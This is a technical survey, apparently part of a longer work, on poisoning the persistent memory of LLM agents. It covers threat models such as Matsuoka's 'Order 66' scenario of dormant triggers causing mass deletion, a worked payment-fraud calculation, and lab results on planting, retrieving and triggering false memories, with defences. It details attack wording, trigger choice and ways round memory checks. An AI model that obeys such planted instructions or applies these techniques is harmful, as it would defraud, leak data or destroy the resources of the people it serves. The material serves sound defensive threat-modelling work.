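The argument runs as follows. Let *X*ᵢ be everything a defence can observe at layer *i*. Call the defence pure if *X*ᵢ alone determines whether it raises an alert. Now take an attack whose payload appears only at some other layer *j*, so that *X*ᵢ looks the same, statistically, with the attack as without it. Then

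Pr(alert | attack) = Pr(alert | no attack)

because the same inputs produce the same alerts. This is valid, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. A camera that films only the lobby cannot record something that happens only in the basement.

The proposition applies only to attacks and defences that meet its assumptions. Chu argues that most defences do read a single layer, but the assumption about the attack is harder to satisfy. The thief's account number enters through the mail tool and leaves through the payment tool, so a check on payments to unfamiliar accounts would detect it even though the payload spent 17 days in memory. Chu's appendix excludes attacks whose payload spans layers, while the main text says that dangerous attacks often do. The proposition therefore leaves out many of the attacks that the survey treats as most serious.

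The separation between layers is also doubtful. Chu gives a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, as an example of a defence that checks layer 1 but has no access to the memory layer. But when the agent retrieves a note, the software puts its text into the prompt, so a filter that checked the whole prompt would check the note too. It might well pass the note as ordinary English without recognising the payload.

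An attack on an undefended layer can still be stopped if it has to cross a defended layer before it does harm. For example, a company with no protection on its agent's memory can prevent a fraudulent payment by phoning the supplier before paying a new account. Chu's conclusion that an attacker can exploit any layer without its own defence does not follow in such cases.

The same reasoning applies to time. The only sign of the fraud in the 18 March log is an account number that differs from the one the company paid in February, so a monitor needs access to February's payment to detect it. For each control, a team should write down what data the control reads and check whether the payload ever appears in that data.

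### The Order 66 model

An attacker needs more than a layer where a payload might rest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, August 2026) examines what else is needed for an attack much larger than a single false invoice. The paper calls its scenario "Order 66", after an order in the Star Wars films that activates a hidden implant in a trusted army and turns the soldiers against their commanders. In the paper's scenario, many AI agent installations contain the same dormant rule. A later message activates the rule, and the agents delete every file and backup they can reach.

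Matsuoka describes a compromised agent as having two patterns of behaviour and a switch between them. Let *a* be the agent's action, *x* the current input, *e* the environment (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), *m* the persistent memory or configuration, and *h* the state of the harness, meaning the software that runs the model and its tools. The probability of each action is

P(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = P₁(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if the trigger is present

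P(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = P₀(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) if it is absent

where P₁ is the malicious behaviour and P₀ the normal one. The trigger can depend on all four of *x*, *e*, *m* and *h*. It might be a phrase, a date, a pair of ordinary words in the same request, or the presence of a certain tool.

This is why testing the model alone reveals so little. A tester who opens a fresh chat with an empty memory and no tools has fixed *m* and *h* at values the attacker may never have intended to use, and will probably see only P₀. The payment agent's weights, for example, are sound, but it pays the thief instead of the supplier when *m* contains the thief's note.

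When an attacker plants the payload after release, the attack has two stages. A seeding message *s* causes the agent to write a rule *r* into memory, and a later message *t* causes the agent to retrieve it and act:

*m*₁ = Write(*m*₀, *r* | *s*)

*a* = π(*x*, *t*, Retrieve(*m*₁, *t*))

Here π is the agent's way of choosing an action. Different people can send *s* and *t*, as the thief and the supplier do in the payment case. A cleanup has to target the place where the payload is stored, because replacing the model changes π but leaves *r* in memory, and deleting notes doesn't remove a payload from the weights.

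#### The shared path and its three entrances

Matsuoka identifies six conditions that every version of the attack needs. Each has a counterpart in the payment fraud, although a single theft is a much smaller event than the one the model describes:

- Implant: a malicious rule is present. Here it is the false account number.
- Dormancy: the rule survives until it is needed. The note is still in memory on 18 March.
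- Activation: something sets it off. The invoice arrives.
- Authority: the agent can take a consequential action. It can send payments.
- Target: something valuable is within reach of that action. The company's bank balance is.
- Failed recovery: nobody detects and repairs the damage in time to limit it. The bank cannot recall the money.

To do harm on a large scale, the attack must also reach many agents, and Matsuoka gives three routes. Someone can put the payload in a popular model or add-on before people install it, then broadcast the trigger. Someone can plant it after installation, for instance in a memory that many agents share, and then broadcast the trigger. Or infected agents can pass it to one another, as a computer worm does. Written as a logical formula, the attack succeeds when

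core and [(release reach and trigger reach) or (seeding reach and trigger reach) or peer spread]

where "core" means all six conditions together, and each kind of reach means reaching enough agents to cause the harm in question.

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every path. Every path needs all six core conditions, so removing any one of them is enough. A defender who can't do that must make the part in square brackets false. This requires removing peer spread, which is enough by itself to make that part true, and also removing either trigger reach or both release reach and seeding reach. The minimal cut sets outside the core are therefore {trigger reach, peer spread} and {release reach, seeding reach, peer spread}.

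This is ordinary fault-tree logic, as Matsuoka acknowledges, but a company can use it to see which routes its defenses leave open. A company that scans every model before installing it has closed one of the three routes. If it also filters incoming messages for triggers, it still has to deal with agents infecting each other.

A defender can enforce some cut sets more fully than others. Keeping every false statement out of memory requires someone to judge whether statements are true. Limiting authority can be simpler, because a payment system outside the agent can refuse any account that isn't on a list, whatever the agent's memory contains. Matsuoka recommends such controls because they work even if nobody finds the payload. However, the agent must be unable to bypass or change the check. If the payment agent maintains the list of approved accounts, it will have added the thief's account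 by the evening of 1 March.

The pair that includes trigger reach is also weak when the trigger is an everyday event. Matsuoka lists dates among the possible triggers, and a company cannot stop its agents from learning the date. It also would not want to stop real invoices from arriving. In such cases, a defender has to rely on the core or on the three-part cut.

#### How infection spreads between two kinds of agent

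How serious a problem it is when agents infect one another depends, as with a disease, on how many new infections each infected agent causes. Matsuoka illustrates this with made-up numbers for two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents sometimes read what the networked ones produce.

Suppose that, before anyone removes it, each infected networked agent infects on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. As a matrix, with the source in the rows and the new infections in the columns:

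*B* = [0.75, 0.40; 0.55, 0.45]

The infection grows even though each infected agent causes, on average, fewer than one new infection in its own class (0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for isolated ones), because agents also infect the other class. For example, 100 infected networked agents infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents. Those 115 infect about 126 more, which in turn infect about 138. Looking at each class separately would leave out the infections that cross between them and lead to the wrong conclusion that the infection will die out.

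The long-run growth factor per generation is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, called its spectral radius ρ. For a two-by-two matrix it comes from the sum of the diagonal, 1.20, and the determinant, 0.75 × 0.45 − 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.1175:

ρ = (1.20 + √(1.20² − 4 × 0.1175)) / 2 = 1.092

Above one, the infection grows on average. Matsuoka then supposes that the defender isolates messages, quarantines imported files, makes startup settings unchangeable and removes infected agents faster. The matrix becomes

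*B* = [0.35, 0.08; 0.10, 0.12]

and ρ falls to 0.381. Now 100 infected agents lead to 43, then 17, then 6.

A shortcut is to check whether *bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), where *a* and *d* are the within-class numbers, both below one, and *b* and *c* are the cross-class numbers. The infection grows exactly when this holds. It holds in the baseline, where 0.22 is greater than 0.1375, but not with the controls, where 0.008 is far below 0.572. A team can therefore reduce the spread a lot by cutting just one of the two crossings, because that lowers *bc*.

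The spectral radius measures growth per generation, not per day. At 1.092, the number of new infections doubles in about eight generations. That takes just over a week if a generation lasts a day, but more than four months if each payload lies dormant for 17 days before it spreads. The delay slows the spread, but it may also let each infected agent infect more of the others, because an agent that shows no symptoms is likely to stay in service longer.

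Matsuoka's calculation assumes that infected agents act independently, that conditions stay constant, and that plenty of uninfected agents always remain. Real agents often share a model, a password or a supplier, so they would tend to fail together. A payload in a popular update reaches all of its users at once, which the matrix does not describe.

#### What the public record shows

Matsuoka reviewed public sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident that covered the full path from a dormant payload, through activation in many agents, to widespread destruction. Parts of the path had occurred separately in real systems. Matsuoka also notes that unreported private incidents might exist.

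Under Matsuoka's rule for combining such evidence, evidence for each step shows that the step is feasible, but not that anyone has carried out the whole attack or that a step would succeed as often in combination as it did alone. If one laboratory gets agents to store a payload 90% of the time and another gets different agents to act on one 80% of the time, those results do not justify reporting a 72% success rate for the two steps together.

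### The payment fraud as a race

A company can still do this kind of calculation for its own agent, using rates measured on that agent. In the payment fraud, either the agent acts on the false note, or the note disappears first because someone deletes it, a correction replaces it, or it expires. The mathematics is the same as for a radioactive atom that can decay in two ways. All the numbers below are invented.

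Suppose the agent stores the false account number with probability 0.6. Tasks that involve this supplier come up once in ten days on average, or 0.1 a day. For each such task the software retrieves the note with probability 0.5, and the agent then acts on it with probability 0.7. A stored note therefore causes harm at a rate of

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035 a day

Suppose also that notes have a half-life of 30 days if nothing else happens, which gives a removal rate of ln 2 / 30, or about 0.0231 a day.

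Together the two rates make 0.0581 a day. The chance that a stored note is still waiting after *t* days, neither used nor removed, is e^(−0.0581*t*). Adding up the chance of harm over all future days gives 0.035 / 0.0581, or about 0.60, which is simply harm's share of the total rate. Including the chance that the agent stores the note in the first place,

P(harm) = 0.6 × 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.0231) ≈ 0.36

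When harm occurs, the mean delay is 1 / 0.0581, or about 17 days, but half of the losses come within 12 days and more than one in six come after a month.

The same formula shows how much time a defender has. By 10 March, nine days after the forged email, the chance that the money is already gone is about 0.15. Someone who finds and deletes the note that day removes the remaining 0.21 chance of losing it.

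Now suppose the company starts to audit the memory, and the audit finds bad notes at a rate of 0.1 a day, so that a note lasts ten days on average before the audit catches it. This adds a third competitor to the race:

P(harm) = 0.6 × 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.0231 + 0.1) ≈ 0.13

Other changes can be compared in the same way.

| Change to the example | Chance of harm | Mean delay when harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
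| None | 0.36 | 17 days |
| The agent stores the note half as often | 0.18 | 17 days |
| The agent acts on the note half as often | 0.26 | 25 days |
| Notes have a half-life of 15 days | 0.26 | 12 days |
| An audit finds bad notes at 0.1 a day | 0.13 | 6 days |
| Relevant tasks come every day | 0.56 | 3 days |

Halving the chance that the agent stores the malicious note halves the expected harm. Making the agent half as likely to act on a stored note reduces the harm by much less, because a note that doesn't mislead it about one invoice can still mislead it about the next.

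With the audit in place, the remaining losses happen sooner, after six days on average, because the audit has prevented the slower ones. A company that estimated delay only from successful frauds might conclude that attackers don't wait, and stop auditing for old notes.

#### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that whether a note is retrieved for one task is independent of whether it is retrieved for another. Real retrieval is more consistent. If the wording of a note scores badly against one request about the supplier, it will probably score badly against the next. Suppose that half of all false notes are retrieved every time and the other half never are, which gives the same average retrieval of 0.5. The chance of harm falls from 0.36 to 0.23, since half of the notes are harmless. But an attacker who has a copy of the software can test the wording and use only notes that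 are retrieved every time, which raises the chance to 0.45.

The formula also assumes that invoices, deletions and audits happen at steady random rates, though many follow a schedule. A thorough review every 20 days catches a bad note after ten days on average, just like the random audit, but the chance of harm is 0.15 instead of 0.13. The difference could be much larger if the attacker knows the dates and sends the email the day after a review.

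Whether a false note is removed may also depend on whether the agent uses it. Some systems delete notes that nobody has used recently, so a false note that the agent keeps retrieving will outlast true notes that go unused. Wording that persuades an agent to save a claim may also persuade it to act on the claim later. If so, measuring the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results will give the wrong probability for the whole attack.

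A more serious problem arises when the attacker chooses the trigger. Leong (2026) tested this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with simulated email agents that had stored an instruction to copy outgoing mail to an attacker's address. When the later task was to review stored policies and draft a status email, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sent the attacker nothing in 40 runs, but it also sent almost no email to anyone, since the task only called for a draft. When a follow-up task supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked the material in all 20 runs. Two other models went from leaking in 0 of 40 runs on the first task to 5 of 20 and 6 of 20 on the follow-up.

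The follow-up was exploratory, with only 20 runs per model, but for GPT-5.4 the difference is too large to be random variation. The 0.7 in the payment example therefore depends on the task as well as the agent. A company that measured its agent on a task like Leong's first one would enter zero for the chance of action and calculate that it was safe.

In the payment case, the thief could send ten forged invoices in the supplier's name that same afternoon instead of waiting for the supplier. If each one has a 0.35 chance of working and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one works is 0.99, and the overall chance of harm rises to 0.59. An audit that takes ten days would have almost no effect. However, ten invoices in an afternoon may attract attention that a single delayed email would not. The thief could instead keep the delay and choose its length, for instance by sending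 the invoice when the bookkeeper is on holiday.

The attacker can also try the storage step more than once. Xu, Dai and Zhang point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) that a temporary injection can persist into later sessions if untrusted content can be written directly to a persistent store. Each new email is then another attempt. If each of *N* emails has an independent chance *p* of leaving a false note, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 0.6, three emails give a chance of about 0.94.

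This formula gives a reasonable probability for an attacker who plants a payload and leaves it alone, but its estimate is too low for one who can test wording, repeat attempts and choose when to trigger the payload. It is better for comparing defences than for predicting losses, and a team should run the comparison twice, once with random triggers and once with triggers the attacker controls. Laboratory studies such as *Hidden in Memory* (2026) provide measured rates to start from, though only for particular models and memory systems.

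### A procedure for a particular agent

*Trojan Hippo Bench* describes an attack that works only if the agent has a persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content, and a tool that sends data out. The payment agent has all three. A threat model should broaden the third condition to include any tool that can do damage, such as one that moves money.

For an agent that meets the conditions, modeling starts with a list of every store that outlasts a session. This includes more than the memory feature, which is all that teams tend to consider. Matsuoka's instructions for recovering from an attack provide a longer list, since a payload could be stored in anything an investigator would have to rebuild. The list includes startup prompts, identity files, add-on skills, tool descriptions, hooks that run automatically, search indexes, summaries, records of past tasks, memory databases and the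 model itself.

For each store, the team records five things: who writes to it, who reads it, how long entries last, the most authority any later reader has, and how someone would trace and remove a bad entry. For the payment agent, the result might look like this.

| Store | Writers | Later readers | Lifetime | Greatest authority of a later reader | Tracing and removing a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
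| Memory notes | The agent and, through it, anyone who can email the company | Every session | Until someone deletes them | Sending payments | Each note should name its source email; delete the note and anything based on it |
| Inbox | Anyone | Sessions that read or search mail | Years | Sending payments, by way of the notes | Message headers; quarantine the email |
| Payment history | The agent | Sessions that look for a precedent | Years, by law | Sending payments | Mark the payment as fraudulent, since nobody may delete it |
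| Scheduled jobs | Staff, and the agent if it has the tool | The scheduler | Until someone cancels them | Whatever the job can do with nobody present | Record who created each job; cancel it |
| Tools and their descriptions | Their suppliers, at each update | Every session | Until the next update | Everything the agent can do | Keep version records; go back to a known version |
| Model weights | The model's supplier | Every session | Until the company changes models | Everything the agent can do | The company can rarely trace the cause; replace the model |

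The column for writers is the easiest to get wrong because it has to include indirect writers, such as everyone who can email the payment agent. Indirect writing can also pass through several agents. If a second agent summarises the notes in a weekly report that a third agent reads, anyone who can email the payment agent can also write indirectly to the third agent.

The team should assume that an attack planted in a note can gain the authority of the most powerful session that will ever read the note or anything based on it, even if the session that wrote the note could do very little. The team should determine that authority from the passwords and permissions the reading session holds. An instruction in the prompt telling the agent not to make large payments doesn't reduce it.

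Rows deserve attention first when an outsider is among the writers and a reader has serious authority, especially if the entries last for months. For these rows, the team can estimate the rates in the payment calculation and see which control would help most. It can also look for the easiest condition to remove from Matsuoka's core. For the memory notes, that condition is probably authority, which the team could remove with a rule in the banking system that holds the first payment to any new account until a person has phoned the supplier.

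The team should then test the table by planting something harmless, such as an email giving a false phone number for a made-up supplier, and checking some sessions later whether the agent uses it. Chu recommends at least five session changes between planting the entry and checking for its use. The test must also give the agent a chance to find the entry. Leong's early screen of 21 models gave a reassuring result, but the agents had no malicious documents to retrieve. The result did not hold once the documents were in place.

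Removal needs a separate test because the same false claim may be stored in more than one place. When Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall memories, some models found the attacker's instruction again in the document collection it had come from and carried it out. Similarly, if someone deletes the payment agent's false note on 10 March but leaves the forged email in the inbox, the agent may search the mail for the supplier's bank details on 18 March, find the email, and pay the thief. Whoever cleans up therefore has to trace the note back to its source and forward to everything the agent wrote after reading it, which is possible only if the logs from 1 March still exist.

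## Laboratory experiments on poisoned agent memory

The payment calculation used invented probabilities that the agent stores a false note, retrieves it and acts on it. Researchers have measured such probabilities on working agents, with results ranging from 0% to almost 100%. Much of the variation depends on the attacker's access, how the agent's memory works, and whether the later task is related to the planted note.

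### From database access to ordinary questions

In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker inserts records directly into the agent's memory, or into a knowledge base that the agent searches, and links them to a trigger in a later request. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) treats this as a strong assumption about access. It would be one for the payment agent, because the thief would first have to break into the company's database. AgentPoison tests what a bad record does once it is in the store, and assumes that the attacker can put it there, which the forged email did on 1 March.

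Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary questions to the agent. It works on agents that save each request with their solution and, when a new request comes in, look up the most similar past cases for the model to imitate.

Suppose a dishonest hospital employee wants the records agent to return patient B's data whenever anyone asks about patient A. The employee asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's file has moved to B's number. The agent accepts this, works out an answer from B's data and saves the whole case. The employee then asks again with a shorter remark, so that the saved cases look more like the question an honest doctor would ask. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves those cases, follows their example and returns B's data.

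Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a general question-answering agent, which retrieved three, four or five past cases per request. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these tests, injection succeeded more than 95% of the time on every agent and dataset, and the final attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets.

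MINJA requires the attacker and the victim to share one memory. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, call this unrealistic because users typically have their own. Doctors in a hospital might well share one, though, since a query that one doctor has worked out is useful to the next. MINJA therefore fits an office where many employees use the same agent, but it provides little evidence about an outsider who can only send the agent email.

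### The same attack on a memory already in use

MINJA's high success rates came largely from agents with little in their memories. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on a health-record agent and varied what its memory held beforehand. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the malicious remark, and ran the agent on two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the attacker's requests, an innocent user asked how long one of the patients had spent in intensive care. The attack succeeded if the agent answered with the other patient's data.

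| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six honest records concerned the patient under attack, yet they were enough to stop nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three records. Doubling the attacker's requests from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more records did. With six honest records and four malicious ones in memory, an agent that retrieves ten gets all of them. The search then filters nothing out, and the 38% measures how often the model follows the malicious examples when it also sees the honest ones.

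When attacks failed, they seem to have failed at different stages for the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the malicious records reached the prompt only about a quarter of the time. With Llama, the paper reports an injection rate of 99.95% but no successful attacks, which suggests that the agent stored the records but followed the honest examples. These figures warrant some caution, because the paper uses "injection" for both getting into storage and getting into the prompt, and 50 trials cannot produce a rate of 99.95%.

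Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack, but their evidence comes from six records and one patient. Their agent also searched by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one request into another. Every character of a malicious remark adds to that distance, so a short honest question has an advantage that it might not have in a search by meaning. The victim's protection depends on how many honest records resemble the later request, and a company may have none for a supplier it has just started using.

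### *Hidden in Memory*: an outsider with a document

*Hidden in Memory* describes an attack that is closer to the payment fraud. The attacker controls a document, web page or email that the user gives to an assistant, but has no access to the assistant's memory, instructions or the later conversation. The attacker tries to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user, such as a preference for one brand of drink or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address.

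The researchers used two language models to find effective wording. One proposed templates that could carry any false memory, and the other read the failed attempts and suggested why they failed. The researchers then chose the template that worked best on assistants not used in the search. They could also reword the false memory to resemble the user's likely requests, so that a similarity search would be more likely to return it.

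#### Getting the memory stored

The storage test used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change the assistant's behaviour in conversation. In the other 200, it was meant to change the assistant's actions, such as how it used a tool. A separate language model judged whether the saved memory meant what the attacker intended.

When GPT-5.5 itself decided what to save, it saved 99.8% of the conversational memories (the figure in the paper's abstract) and 91.5% of those aimed at actions. When a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided instead, the rates were 75.0% and 46.5%.

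Much of the attack's success comes from searching for effective wording. A simpler attack, which adds a fake user review to the document, got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the conversational memories. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it document layouts and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the software around the model matters too.

Warning the assistant not to save memories just because a document contains instructions to do so helped some models. An automatically refined version of that warning cut storage of conversational memories on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose back to 64.6% when the attacker could tune the template against the warning. Marking off untrusted text and adding a strict reminder kept the storage rate on GPT-5.5 below 5% even against a tuned attack, but the rate on DeepSeek V4-Pro was still 67.4% with the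 same markers and reminder.

#### Retrieving it and acting on it

For the later stages, the researchers mixed false memories with harmless ones and started a new conversation without the document. They tested 200 memories of each kind. The action tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half of the later tasks concerned the subject of the false memory.

The table gives the results for actions on related tasks. The last column multiplies the other three.

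| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |

The 60 to 89% in the fourth column is the other headline result of *Hidden in Memory*, but the paper's published descriptions define this percentage differently. It is a share of successful retrievals in the preprint's abstract, a share of successful injections in the abstract on the site of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the rate of retrieval itself in the paper's introduction.

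The paper's definitions show that the preprint is correct. The usage rate counts only sessions in which the false memory was in the model's context, and the 60 to 89% figure matches that rate for actions on related tasks. The rate on unrelated tasks was 6 to 17%, which neither abstract mentions. As a share of successful injections, the related-task figure would be about 56 to 85%, which is only slightly lower because the software almost always retrieved the false memory when the task was related to it.

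The 99.8% and the 60 to 89% also come from different tests, one of conversation and the other of actions, so they can't be multiplied together. The researchers' end-to-end figures, which measure all three stages together, range from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions on related tasks and from 41.0% to 73.9% for conversation. On unrelated tasks, no model exceeds 5.0%.

Even within the action tests, multiplying the storage rate by the action rate gives too high an estimate. For GPT-5.4 the result is 79%, about 13 points above the highest coupled figure for any model, so the coupled figures are a better guide for a threat model. The gap may arise because the memories that are easiest to plant are not the ones an assistant is most willing to act on, or because the memories in the related tasks were harder to store than the full set.

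The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why a team needs to see the stages separately. The model rarely saved memories aimed at actions, but it acted on 60% of them once they were in its context. Because its resistance was almost entirely at the point of storage, that resistance would not help if a false note reached its memory by another route, such as a store shared with an agent that saves such notes more readily.

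The researchers also took attacks that had worked in their test setup and tried them on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each site saved 24 of 25 false memories. This confirms that the attacks carry over to the real websites, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed in general, because the researchers chose ones that had already worked.

### Four routes into memory

If the software around a model matters this much, a team needs to know which parts of it let an outsider write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four routes:

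- **Explicit instruction:** a text tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- **Standing policy:** the agent's own instructions tell it to save whatever is relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the software saves a summary of the conversation to memory. An attacker can repeat a claim so that the summary treats it as important.
- **Experience:** the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, along with any step the attacker slipped into it.

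Researchers tested six attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using 3,240 cases covering email, web browsing, files and other common work. The attacker could only place text in material the agent would read. A judge model checked whether the agent's memory contained the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it, and then whether the agent's behaviour reflected it in a separate session.

Dash and colleagues measured later use only in cases where storage had succeeded, so here multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases that succeeded at both stages. The table shows the storage rate and this share.

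| Attack | Route | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Explicit instruction | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated many times | Compaction | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| A false statement of fact | Standing policy | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
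| A fake record of an earlier success | Standing policy | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A bad step in a procedure | Experience | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between them comes from their design. Hermes is easier to poison because of the same features that make it better at remembering. It saves more readily, and it condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, which is less than 400 words of English. It also puts its memory into the prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to.

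The false statement of fact most closely matches the forged email. The invented 0.6 chance of storage in the payment example is near the rate for Hermes and more than seven times the rate for OpenClaw. The false statement was also hard to detect as it came in. PromptArmor, the best overall of four detectors that Dash and colleagues tried, flagged 84% of attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as an explicit command, but only 42.5% of those without one.

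The fake record of an earlier success uses the same idea as MemoryGraft, an attack that Srivastava and He published in 2025. MemoryGraft poisons the past experiences that an agent looks up for guidance. The agent then takes a harmful step because its records list the step as a past success.

Dash and colleagues tested only one model, and others might behave differently. In the email, Slack and web cases, they gave the agent the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. An agent reading a real inbox might get no such warning, so these rates could be too low.

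### A web agent that keeps everything it sees

Some agents keep a full record of each task instead of choosing what to save. Zou and colleagues attacked web agents of this kind with a method called eTAMP. The attacker writes a product description or forum post containing an instruction that applies only on another website. In their example, an agent reads such a page while buying a guitar and completes the purchase normally. Later, the user asks the agent to find reviews of the guitar on a forum. The agent looks up the shopping session for context, finds the instruction and opens the attacker's link.

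A rule that confines the agent to the website it is working on would not stop this attack, because the agent is allowed to read the shop's website during one task and act on the forum during the next.

The headline success rates were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates measure only the last stage of the attack, because the researchers inserted the malicious text into a record of the earlier task and placed that record in the prompt for the later one, so storage and retrieval could not fail. They also paired tasks on similar subjects, reasoning that a real search would probably connect them.

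In a further test, with about 280 pairs of tasks per setting, the agents browsed freely and might never visit the poisoned page. GPT-OSS-120B saw the page in 75.2% of runs, and the basic version of the attack succeeded in 13.5%. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 75.7% and 4.6%. The test still guaranteed retrieval, so the success rate might be even lower with a real search.

The 32.5% attack success rate against GPT-5-mini came from tests in which the second website malfunctioned. Zou and colleagues made the site drop clicks and garble text, and wrote the planted instruction to apply when the agent ran into such problems. This raised success rates by up to eight times. The attacker doesn't have to cause the fault, so a team listing possible triggers should include errors and outages as well as tasks.

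### Harm spread over several records or held back

In most of these attacks a single record carries the whole payload. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, compare that case with two others, using 1,227 test cases that people had checked by hand. They call the three cases levels:

- **Level 1, one harmful record:** the memory says that a company's software service has moved to an address which belongs to the attacker.
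- **Level 2, several records that look harmless:** one says the company has two systems, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address. The agent puts them together and sends its work to the attacker.
- **Level 3, a dormant record:** the memory tells the agent to copy a certain address when it sends the end-of-month financial report. It has no purpose until someone asks for that report.

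In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the attacker could send the agent text through user messages, tool results or messages from other agents, but had no direct access to the memory database. They ran each case five times on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three memory designs. An attack succeeded if the agent's later answer matched the one the attacker wanted. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 62.6% of tests on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 54.7%.

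| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favour reliable sources during retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter out unusual memories | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Check consistency before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Have a language model judge each memory before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Combination of source, consistency and anomaly checks | 4% | 12% | 14% |

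The consistency check stops about nine in ten otherwise successful attacks at level 1 but fewer than two in three at the other levels. Gao and colleagues conclude that checks before saving have a structural blind spot, because they are applied before the circumstances that make a record harmful arise. The results support a milder conclusion, since the combined defence stops about four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks at level 3. It lowers the agents' accuracy on normal tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

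Some of the attacks may also be easier to spot than the argument requires. The third record in the level 2 example contains the attacker's address, and the dormant record in the level 3 example is an order to send financial reports to an unfamiliar address. A suspicious reader could question either record before saving it. An attacker who rewrote the records to get past the defence might do better than this fixed set of cases.

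#### Checking that the planted record caused the harm

Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the retrieved set and ran the same request again. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the level. Since everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the planted records caused the errors.

For level 2 they also measured whether records work together. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer after removing record *i*, Δⱼ the change after removing record *j*, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing both. The interaction is

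Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a change of 1 means the attacker's answer disappears. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either record is enough alone, removing only one changes nothing, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If the records contribute separately, Ω = 0. The measured average was 0.176, with a joint effect of 0.478, so the records depended on one another to some extent.

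That dependence makes level 2 attacks less reliable. Across the defences that act before saving, 39% of level 2 cases got past the defence, but the agent did not retrieve all the planted records together. When it did retrieve them all, 84% of cases ended in a corrupted answer. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes a related attack, EvoBreak, that spreads its influence over several tasks, each harmless when examined separately.

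The dormant records had some effect even without their trigger. Removing one changed the score by 0.414 on average when the trigger was present, 0.242 more than under normal conditions. If both averages cover the same cases, removing a record changed the score by about 0.17 when its trigger was absent. A defender who compared an agent's answers with and without each memory might therefore notice some of these records before the trigger appears.

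### What stands in for the delay

The procedures in these studies can all be run without waiting days between the attack and the harm. *Hidden in Memory* starts a new session, as do Dash and colleagues. Zou and colleagues start a new task, and Gao and colleagues separate the planting from the harm by turns of interaction. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) uses the same kind of design, in which an agent answers a question about a poisoned document, then creates a calendar event in a later interaction and adds the attacker's account to the guest list.

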